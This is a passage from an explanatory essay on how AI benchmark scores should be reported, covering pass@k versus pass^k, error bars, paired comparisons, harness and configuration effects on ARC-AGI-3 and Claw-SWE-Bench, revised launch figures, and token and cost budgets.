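where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The score for the benchmark is the average over all tasks. If a system succeeds on 3 of 5 attempts at a task, there are 10 ways to choose two of those attempts. Only one of the 10 pairs consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 90%. Three of the pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 30%.

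Squaring the 60% success rate gives 36% for pass^2, an estimate that is too high on average. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at a task, so its true pass^2 is 25%. In two attempts, it will succeed twice a quarter of the time and once half the time. Squaring the observed rate gives 100% in the first case and 25% in the second, for an average of 37.5%. The formula with combinations gives 100% and 0%, for the correct average of 25%.

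Nor can a reader work out pass@k or pass^k from the published average. These three invented systems all score 62% on 100 tasks with one attempt each, on average:

| How the system succeeds | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on 62 tasks, never on 38 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Always on 50, half the time on 24, never on 26 | 62% | 73% | 51% |
| 62% of the time on every task | 62% | 99% | 9% |

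In *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, Zhou (2026) gave 16 models 100 short programming problems, with two versions of the prompt and five attempts per problem under each. The share of attempts that passed was always higher than the share of problems a model solved every time, by up to 17.8 points. The two measures were very closely correlated (0.985), so either would separate strong models from weak ones. But they sometimes ranked closely matched models differently, and a buyer is likely to be choosing between such models.

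Agents have more opportunities to go wrong, and the evidence suggests that their consistency is improving more slowly than their capability. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* describes a study that ran agents based on 14 models five times on each task in a general assistant benchmark and a customer service benchmark. Over 18 months of releases, accuracy rose rapidly but reliability improved only modestly. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers 24 months, reports moderate reliability gains in highly structured environments and almost none in open-ended ones.

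The agents in that study received differently worded instructions each time. This is closer to real use, since two customers rarely ask for a refund in the same words, but it mixes two causes of inconsistency. If an agent succeeds three times out of five, it may be unpredictable, or it may consistently fail on two of the wordings. A tester can separate the two causes by repeating each wording several times.

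ARC Prize bases each result on a single run, so its scores cannot show how consistent a model is. Readers should therefore not make much of a lead of a point or two. Using a single run is a reasonable choice for a small non-profit testing expensive models, and the foundation publishes recordings of the ARC-AGI-3 runs.

### Error bars

For one attempt at each of N tasks, the standard error of a success rate p is

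SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way. For System X's 62 passes in 100 tasks, that comes to about 9.5 points. To cut this margin to 3 points, the tester would need about 1,000 tasks.

The formula is unreliable when there are very few successes. Fable 5's 3% on AA-Briefcase is 3 of the 91 tasks, for which the formula gives an interval that starts below zero. The Wilson interval, which handles small counts better, runs from about 1% to 9%. On another 91 tasks like these, Fable 5 might well complete one or seven.

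Testers who can't get more tasks often run the same ones several times. Five attempts at each of the 100 tasks give 500 results, and using N = 500 in the formula cuts the margin from 9.5 points to 4.3. This is a mistake, because five attempts at one task are not five independent pieces of evidence about how the system does on other tasks. If the tester happened to choose an unusually easy task, all five results will be too favourable.

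The correct method is to average the attempts at each task first and then treat the 100 averages as the data. The variance of the final score has two parts:

SE² = (variance between tasks) / N + (average variance within a task) / (N × attempts per task)

Extra attempts shrink only the second part. Take the System X that always passes 50 tasks, passes 24 half the time and never passes 26. Its variance is 0.1756 between tasks and 0.06 within them:

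| Attempts per task | Correct margin | Margin if all attempts counted as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 9.5 points | ± 9.5 points |
| 5 | ± 8.5 points | ± 4.3 points |
| Unlimited | ± 8.2 points | ± 0 |

Repeating the tasks helps far more with the narrower question of how System X does on these particular 100 tasks. Five attempts per task cut the standard error for that question from about 2.4 points to 1.1. Publishers should say which of the two questions an error bar applies to, since both kinds look the same on a chart.

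### Comparing two systems

Suppose System Y passes 70 of the same 100 tasks. Its interval runs from 61% to 79%, and System X's from about 52% to 72%. On some leaderboards, the two systems would tie. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, a ranking of models on 2,700 expert-level questions, puts one model above another only if their 95% intervals do not overlap. This rule prevents meaningless differences in rank, but it is too strict as a test of which system is better, because intervals can overlap even when there is good evidence of a difference.

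A paired comparison uses the fact that both systems faced the same tasks. Hard tasks pull both scores down together, so they say little about which system is better. The tester subtracts one system's result from the other's on each task, and then calculates the standard error of those differences:

SE of the difference = (standard deviation of the differences) / √N

Suppose both systems pass 60 tasks and both fail 28, while System Y alone passes 10 and System X alone passes 2. Y leads by 8 points with a paired margin of 6.6 points each way, so the interval runs from about 1 to 15 points in Y's favour. Ignoring the pairing would widen the margin to 13 points and make the result inconclusive. An exact test supports the same conclusion as the paired interval. If the 12 disagreements were coin tosses, a split at least as lopsided as 10 to 2 would occur only about 4% of the time.

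The same two scores could come from systems whose results differ on many more tasks. If Y alone passed 24 tasks and X alone passed 16, the lead would still be 8 points, but the paired margin would be about 12 points. Readers can't distinguish these cases using only the scores of 62% and 70%, so publishers who want others to be able to compare systems need to release the result for each task.

### Humanity's First Exam

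In *Humanity's First Exam* (24 November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google built a benchmark that uses the stricter definition of success. It contains questions that most people find easy and tests whether models get them right every time. One question shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

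The benchmark has 544 prompts, some with images, in 136 families of four. Each family consists of an original question and close variants of it. To pass a family under the strictest measure, family pass^4, a model has to answer all four prompts correctly in all four attempts, which makes 16 correct answers. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models:

| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Single attempts (pass@1) | 96% to 98% |
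| Family pass@4 | 100% |
| Family pass^4 | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The top five models can answer every question, but not every time. Across all 18 models, the gap between family pass@4 (at least one of four attempts succeeds) and family pass^4 (all four succeed) ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Some models that look almost perfect on the first measure therefore fail most families on the second.

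The best models' errors cluster in particular families of questions. If a model got each answer right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers in a family right only 0.97^16 = 61% of the time. The top five models did so much more often. Across the benchmark, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. A company that processes only text may therefore see fewer failures than the overall score suggests.

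Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also required that a failure look absurd for such a capable model. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it excludes the simple questions that all five models answered correctly every time, so the failure rate is higher than it would be on a random sample of simple everyday questions.

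Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit more everyday questions that current models get wrong, in a competition that runs until 15 December. If Google adds those questions to the benchmark, scores may fall even though no model has become less reliable.

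## Declaring the configuration: model, settings and harness

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. The games and the scoring rule were the same, so the difference came from the configuration. A configuration is everything a tester chooses about a system before the test: the model version, settings, harness, tools and safeguards. The argument over which configuration to use had begun in July, with an older model.

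### What the model could remember

Memory matters in ARC-AGI-3 because players have to discover the rules as they go. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, it said its official leaderboard would not use a harness. Every model got the same short system prompt, with an instruction to win the game and a note that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. But a program still had to send each screen to the model and control how much of the past went with it, and even a simple program that does this is a harness.

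OpenAI examined this harness because GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. A turn went like this:

1. The harness sent the model the current screen, along with a record of its earlier moves and replies.
2. The model reasoned in private and might work out, say, that a certain block opens a door.
3. It replied with an action and perhaps a brief note.
4. The harness carried out the action, added the reply to the record and discarded the private reasoning.

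On the next turn, the model could see that it had moved left, but not the plan behind the move unless it had written the plan in its reply. It therefore had to work out much of the game again before every action.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, no more than 42 screens fit. *ARC-AGI-3* mentions one level that takes about 50 actions. Even a model that played it efficiently would lose its first observations before finishing.

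OpenAI turned on two settings in its API, the interface through which other programs use its models. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so its conclusions from turn 5 are still available on turn 20. Compaction summarises a conversation that has grown too long, so an early discovery can remain available after the screens that led to it are gone. With both settings on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also used about a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn.

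This is good evidence that the official harness had held Sol back. The comparison changes both settings at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

Sol's 38.3% also doesn't show that it is better than Claude Opus 5, although The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares that score with Opus 5's 30.2%. OpenAI ran Sol on the public games at maximum reasoning effort. ARC Prize ran Opus 5 on the semi-private games in the official harness and, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026), tested the model only at high effort because time was short. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the choice of games alone could explain much of its lead over Opus 5.

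### Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses that the organization was using by September. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the developer designed for the model, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

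| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The score depends heavily on reasoning effort in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

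The Provider Adapter scores are too close together to say which effort level is best, since each comes from a single run. The 99.9% is the highest of six results that average 98.3%. A publisher who quotes it should say that it is the best of six.

Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort that thinking moves to the private reasoning, which the harness discards. The scores alone can't confirm this explanation, but they show that a higher setting doesn't always give a better result.

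In the 167 cases that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs were also about 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens. Each case is one game at one effort level.

ARC Prize tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. They are not comparable with the human results, because the human testers could not run code.

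### The wrong comparison

OpenAI's launch table listed scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness, with two settings changed to better match real use. The scores for Sol and Opus 5 came from the Standard harness.

Many news outlets repeated the comparison with Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW was one of them, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison. Here are the scores for both models:

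| Model | Standard harness, semi-private games | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% (semi-private games) |

Astra leads by about 55 points with the Standard harness. The launch table showed a lead of 92 points, and the other 37 came from changing the configuration for only one of the models. Comparing 99.9% with 38.3% would be fairer, but those scores come from different games.

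Astra scores much higher than Sol on this benchmark in all of these comparisons. But OpenAI's experiment in July had shown that the two settings could triple Sol's score, so the company had good reason to print Astra's 62.7% as well. A footnote that describes only one model's harness is not enough when the other models used a different one.

The comparison with Opus 5 has the same fault. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that the 30.2% score reflects the Standard harness as much as it reflects Opus 5. Clearing every level doesn't make Opus 5 equal to Astra, because the score also depends on how many actions a system takes.

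### Five tests with revised figures

Other figures in the launch table changed too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that OpenAI had revised its figures for five tests within hours of publishing them. The last column below comes from a later version of the page.

| Test and model | First version, 3 September | Revised version, same day | Later version |
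|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| ExploitBench (June–August), Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
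| HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most results vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, harness and run, and that it had made its changes to give the best estimate of the performance users would get. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores. They also complained that OpenAI's technical documentation for Astra doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without that number, readers can't judge whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is noise.

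The later version of the page makes deliberate inflation a less likely explanation. Five of the eight figures went back to their original values. Of the three that stayed changed, two favour Anthropic's models and the third raised Astra's score by only 0.2 points. Still, anyone who copied the table on the evening of 3 September would have recorded Astra as almost 20 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, when the lead was about 10 in the first and later versions.

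Sol's ExploitBench score shows how much a single setting can matter. OpenAI told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. According to a footnote on the later page, the 5.5% is an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's 39.0% is seven times Sol's lower score but only 3.4 times the higher one.

OpenAI also changed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score before publication. A draft it sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter. The published 99.9% matches the result at high effort. OpenAI's rule is to report the best score at any effort level, so it may simply have switched to the higher-scoring run.

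Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model, harness and grading are still changing. He wants companies to state what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. This would take little effort. OpenAI could have answered most of the questions about its figures with one dated line under the table.

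### A neutral interface or the product's own settings

ARC Prize wants to measure how well a model handles a new problem by itself, but a harness can supply some of the intelligence being tested. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people had made. *ARC-AGI-3* compares its ideal test to an exam taken by a person who walks into a testing centre with no preparation and no outside tools. Giving every model the same plain interface also makes the scores easier to compare.

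OpenAI replies that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and keeps that reasoning available in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. A harness that discards the reasoning tests the model under conditions it wasn't trained for and that users of those products don't encounter. OpenAI therefore recommends comparing models on tests that use its product settings, which serves its own interests but may still be sound advice.

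I think each side is right about the question it wants to answer. A developer who plans to use retained reasoning and compaction should look at the Provider Adapter score, because it describes the system they will run, while a researcher comparing models from several companies under one set of rules should look at the Standard score.

The Standard harness treats all models the same, but it may put some at a greater disadvantage than others. Discarding private reasoning does more harm to a model that relies on it than to one that writes its plans in its replies. The Decoder also raises the question of whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features that Anthropic's interface already had. If so, the July comparison between Sol and Opus 5 was less neutral than it looked.

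Product settings have a similar problem, because each company designs its own. François Chollet, the co-founder of ARC Prize, called this "a potential parity issue" in his reply to OpenAI. He accepts general settings that are available to all users of an API and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, provided that the tester clearly reports the settings and the cost. He rejects harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format.

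ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses separately and labels each one, a change from its position in March. A full label for Astra's higher score might read: "GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private set at high reasoning effort. ARC Prize ran it once, in the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations."

The two-label system may need revising as models change. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, began as a technique that outsiders applied to models and later became part of the models. If developers build compaction and retained reasoning into every API, a test without them will become harder to run and less relevant to the models' users.

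### Harnesses built for the test

An experiment run before ARC-AGI-3 launched helps explain why Chollet excludes harnesses made for the benchmark. ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built a harness that let the model write code to search its own history. With it, the model solved all three original games in about as many actions as people took.

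On the unseen games, the harness's effect varied widely. In a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without it.

Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness carried over to one new game but not the other. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* instead describes the result as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize concludes that results on seen games don't translate to unseen ones, though it would be more accurate to say that they don't translate reliably. Two games are too few to show how often they do.

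Tuning a harness on the test itself makes a score even harder to interpret. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) used a method called Meta-Harness to repeatedly rewrite a harness, GenericAgent, in response to test results. The rewriting raised its scores by 2.8 to 6.6 points, depending on the model. Because they used the same tasks for the rewriting and the final test, they warn that the gains do not show that the new harness would win a fair comparison. A publisher should therefore say which tasks a harness's developers had access to while building it.

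### One model at 19% and at 71%

Claw-SWE-Bench consists of 350 software repairs from 43 projects in eight programming languages. Zheng and colleagues built it to compare general-purpose harnesses, which people use for all kinds of computer work, rather than harnesses made for coding. Each general-purpose harness needs a software adapter to connect it to the benchmark.

The first test used one harness, OpenClaw, with one model, GLM 5.1, and two adapters. The bare adapter gave OpenClaw the task and left the model to write its changes as a patch, a text file that lists the lines to add and remove, with line numbers and some of the surrounding code. One wrong line number or a missing line break at the end can make the whole patch unusable. The full adapter let the model edit the project's files directly, then created the patch itself.

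| Adapter | Tasks solved | Patches that could not be applied |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 19.3% | 69.1% |
| Full | 71.2% | Under 1.5% |

These are averages over three runs. With the bare adapter, only 30.9% of the patches could be applied, and the model solved 19.3% of all tasks, so about 62% of the usable patches were correct. With the full adapter, the figure was about 72%. The bare adapter's usable patches may have come from easier tasks, but most of the 52-point gap in tasks solved clearly came from formatting. Publishing the 19.3% as GLM 5.1's ability to repair software would be misleading, because it mainly measures the model's ability to write patches by hand.

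Zheng and colleagues then compared seven harnesses, all with full adapters, on three models. These are the results without Meta-Harness:

| Harness | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% | 62.8% | 81.7% |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% | 60.9% | 79.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% | 58.3% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1% | 56.8% | 76.5% |
| nanobot | 68.7% | 52.5% | 79.6% |
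| GenericAgent | 62.9% | 38.5% | 71.5% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash comes first, GLM 5.1 second and Qwen 3.6-flash third in every harness. But comparing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in GenericAgent (71.5%) with GLM 5.1 in Hermes Agent (73.1%) would reverse the top two. Using the same harness for all models prevents this mistake, though the size of the gap still depends on the harness. GLM 5.1 leads Qwen 3.6-flash by about 10 points in Hermes Agent and 24 in GenericAgent.

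The comparison is useful because every system got the same task prompt, the same time limit and no internet access except to reach the model. However, as with SWE-bench Pro, many of the project folders initially contained the correct fixes in their history. When Zheng and colleagues removed these and reran eight models on 300 of the tasks, no score went up, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell by 8 points. Each score came from a single run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

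### What to declare

OpenAI's launch page for Astra puts much of the test configuration in footnotes, some of which change what a score means. OpenAI ran ExploitBench without Astra's production safeguards, so the 100% score shows what the model can do without them. The public version refuses to write working attacks. Fable 5.1's score on ExploitGym, a similar test, comes from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions to follow the project's conventions and avoid unnecessary test files. OpenAI says these instructions resemble those in Codex and were not optimised for the test.

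Scores in the same table can also come from different testers. OpenAI ran the Claude models on HealthBench Professional itself, but took Opus 5's score on OSWorld 2.0 from the benchmark's developers.

ARC Prize avoids some of this confusion by publishing a configuration file for each model it tests. One file name in its *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* includes the model's release date, which distinguishes that version from later ones. ARC Prize leaves tools off by default and declares any that it turns on. It never allows web search, because a search could leak the semi-private tasks. It cannot tell whether a model uses tools on the developer's servers, and testers who cannot check this should say so.

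A publisher should declare the following for every score, and repeat it for each model in a comparison if anything differs:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact name and release date, and the hosting company if it isn't the developer |
| Reasoning effort | The level used, and whether the score is the best of several levels |
| Prompts | The full system prompt and task instructions, including any extra text for one model |
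| Tools | Everything the system could use, such as a code interpreter or a browser |
| Internet access | Open, blocked or restricted, and how the tester kept solutions out of reach |
| Memory handling | What carries over between turns, the length limit, and whether the harness deletes or summarises older material |
| Harness version | The name and version of the harness and any adapter, and which test tasks its builders had seen |
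| Safeguards | On or off, and which model answered if the first one refused |
| Dates | When the test took place, and when and why anyone revised the score |
| Tester | Who ran the test, and any connection to the model's developer |

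## Declaring the budget: tokens, money and time

Two testers can run the same model in the same harness and get different scores if one allows the system more tokens, money or time. With a larger budget, a system can think for longer before it acts, check its work and fix mistakes, or start again. Publishers often don't report the budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 papers, announcements, leaderboards and other sources that report results on the benchmarks it used. Of these, 69% stated no token limit, 77% no time limit and 93% no cost limit.

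In an early example of how much spending can matter, the preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 at about $200 a task and 88% at about $20,000. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the cheaper setting used 6 samples per task, while the more expensive one used 1,024 and 172 times as much computing. The score therefore rose by about 5 points for each tenfold increase in computing.

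The dollar figures are rough. ARC Prize's report gives $2,680 for 100 tasks at the cheaper setting, or $27 a task instead of $200. Both figures may describe the same run, which used 33.5 million tokens. That works out to $80 per million tokens at $27 a task, or about $600 at $200 a task. A footnote in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* mentions an estimate based on the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model, so the higher figure may be based on a higher price. Multiplying the two per-task figures by 172 gives about $4,600 and $34,000 a task for the more expensive setting, and neither is close to $20,000. Publishers should give token counts as well as dollars, because later price changes don't affect the number of tokens a run used.

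### When a failure only means "not yet"

FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all of them unsolved in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

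Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the other 338 of 340 attempts ran out of budget. Statisticians call such a result a censored observation. If a medical study ends after five years, the researchers know that the surviving patients lived at least that long, but not how much longer they will live. Similarly, an attempt that stops at $300 shows only that it would have needed more than $300 to succeed, if it could have succeeded at all. It is fair to count the attempt as a failure when measuring what the system can do for $300, but not when measuring what it can do regardless of budget.

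Problem 1, which dates from 1931, shows how close a censored attempt can be to success. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices at the time of the test, so the harness charged Astra at Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had really spent $545 to $572. Another attempt disproved the conjecture before its recorded spending reached $300, at a true cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count this solution because it exceeded the limit. If the harness had used the right prices, it would have stopped the attempt $105 short of the solution, and the attempt would have looked like the other failures.

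The correction cannot undo the mistake's effect on the tool that showed the agent, Astra, its remaining budget. When Astra had really spent $300, the tool still showed about $140 left. With the true figure, Astra might have paced its work differently.

Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, Astra solved five of the problems at least once. It made two to five attempts at each of 56 of the other 63 problems, and all 172 of those attempts failed. A moderately larger budget would therefore have turned few of the original failures into solutions. By 29 October, however, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a collection of proofs that OpenAI released that month, so Astra's failures don't mean the problems are impossible for AI.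 Those solutions did not come from the $300 test, so they do not change Astra's score.

An agent can also fail by submitting a wrong answer with money left, so not every failure is censored. Publishers should say how many failures hit the limit. Suppose 20 of System X's 38 failures hit its limit of two dollars per task. If those 20 attempts had been allowed to continue, the score could have been anywhere from 62% to 82%. If none of the failures had hit the limit, raising it would probably make little difference.

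### Success as a function of budget

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how scores rise with the budget. They tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, using up to 100 tasks from each. Every model made ten attempts at each task. In five attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other five it did not. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the harness stopped it if it kept repeating the same answer. The harness also summarised long conversations so the model could keep working.

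The limits ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues also used existing results from two hacking tests, which had limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens. The study covers 12 models in total.

They recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded. On benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, this gives the score at every budget up to the limit:

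S(t) = (number of attempts that succeeded within t tokens) / (number of attempts)

The table gives the average gain from raising the usual limit to the study's limit. The last column, calculated from the paper's data, covers the attempts in which the model received feedback on whether it was right.

| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Limit in the study | Gain, in percentage points | Failures that ran out of tokens |
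|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 39% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1% |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | Under 1% |

The two large gains are uncertain. Each has a margin of more than 10 points either way, and the FrontierMath gain is based on only 12 public problems.

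The 1.3-point gain on Terminal-Bench may mislead readers, because the "usual" limit of 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median task allows only 15 minutes. Many testers therefore stop well short of that token limit, and raising their limits could add much more than 1.3 points.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses a lower starting point and reports larger gains. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks. The gain was about 22% on maths and academic tasks, although the limit for Humanity's Last Exam was raised only to 5 million. AISI doesn't say whether these are relative gains or percentage points. The 22% is probably relative, because the paper found a gain of only 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam over a much wider range of budgets.

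AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A much longer test, a simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The curves flatten at very different token counts. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if it gains less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, the curves for all six models had flattened by 16,000 tokens. On Terminal-Bench, all six were still improving at 10 million, and on the shorter hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million.

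These curves can't fall, because an attempt counts as a success once any of its answers is right, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores dropped on most benchmarks. A customer who receives only the final answer may therefore gain less from a larger budget than the curve suggests.

### Why the gap between models depends on the limit

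Older models often lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly led to more unproductive steps. Newer models make better use of a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in their analysis and were more consistent on five, but used significantly fewer tokens on only four.

AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take to do it. A low token limit therefore cuts off long tasks first, and these are often the harder tasks that only newer models could have solved.

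AISI estimated 80% time horizons for hacking at different token limits, treating attempts that hit the limit as censored. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The gap between them grew from about 80 minutes to 10 hours, but their ratio rose only from about 3 to 3.5.

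The limit also affects how fast the field seems to progress. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that AISI's horizons doubled every 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. However, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gain less than older ones from splitting a budget across several separate attempts, partly because they solve more tasks on the first attempt.

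### Cost per success

To compare budgets, a tester can calculate how much each success costs:

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

The cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a correctly enforced limit of $300 per attempt, Astra's 68 attempts at the Erdős problems would have cost about $20,300. Two attempts succeeded, so the cost per success would have been about $10,000.

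AISI credits the measure to Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking abilities. They expect the cost per success to be high at a very low limit, where hardly any attempts have time to succeed, then to fall as the limit increases, and then to rise again as more money goes into hopeless attempts. Their hacking tests followed this pattern.

The Erdős results allow a similar calculation. Astra solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, at costs of $47, $84, $150, $183, $218 and $271. If the attempts had gone the same way under lower limits, the results would have been:

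| Limit per attempt | Solved | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 of 6 | $297 | $297 |
| $100 | 2 of 6 | $531 | $266 |
| $200 | 4 of 6 | $864 | $216 |
| $300 | 6 of 6 | $953 | $159 |

The higher limit was less economical for the benchmark as a whole. Because of the pricing mistake, Astra's original run cost about $37,000 and produced three solutions, including the one for problem 1. That is about $12,000 per solution, compared with $10,000 at the intended limit. The lower limit is therefore better for getting as many solutions as possible for the money, but finding out whether Astra can solve problem 1 requires the higher one.

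The average also hides large differences between problems. A mathematician can't pick any of the 68 problems and expect to buy a solution for $10,000. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt and never solved 63 of the others. The cost per success also depends on whether a success means a successful attempt or a solved problem. The $220,000 for all attempts comes to about $16,000 for each of the 14 successful attempts, but $44,000 for each of the five problems solved.

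Cost per success is more misleading when nobody can recognise the failures. Lean rejects faulty proofs automatically, so a mathematician can keep paying for attempts until one passes. If a legal memo costs $1 and is right 10% of the time, the formula gives $10 per success, but a client who buys ten memos may have no way to tell which one is right. Models have the same difficulty with their own answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing resubmissions raised the score by 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether it was right, but by only 9.3 points when it didn't.

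Even when an expert can recognise the failures, the checking may cost more than the attempts. The formula then becomes

cost per success = (cost per attempt + cost of checking) / success rate

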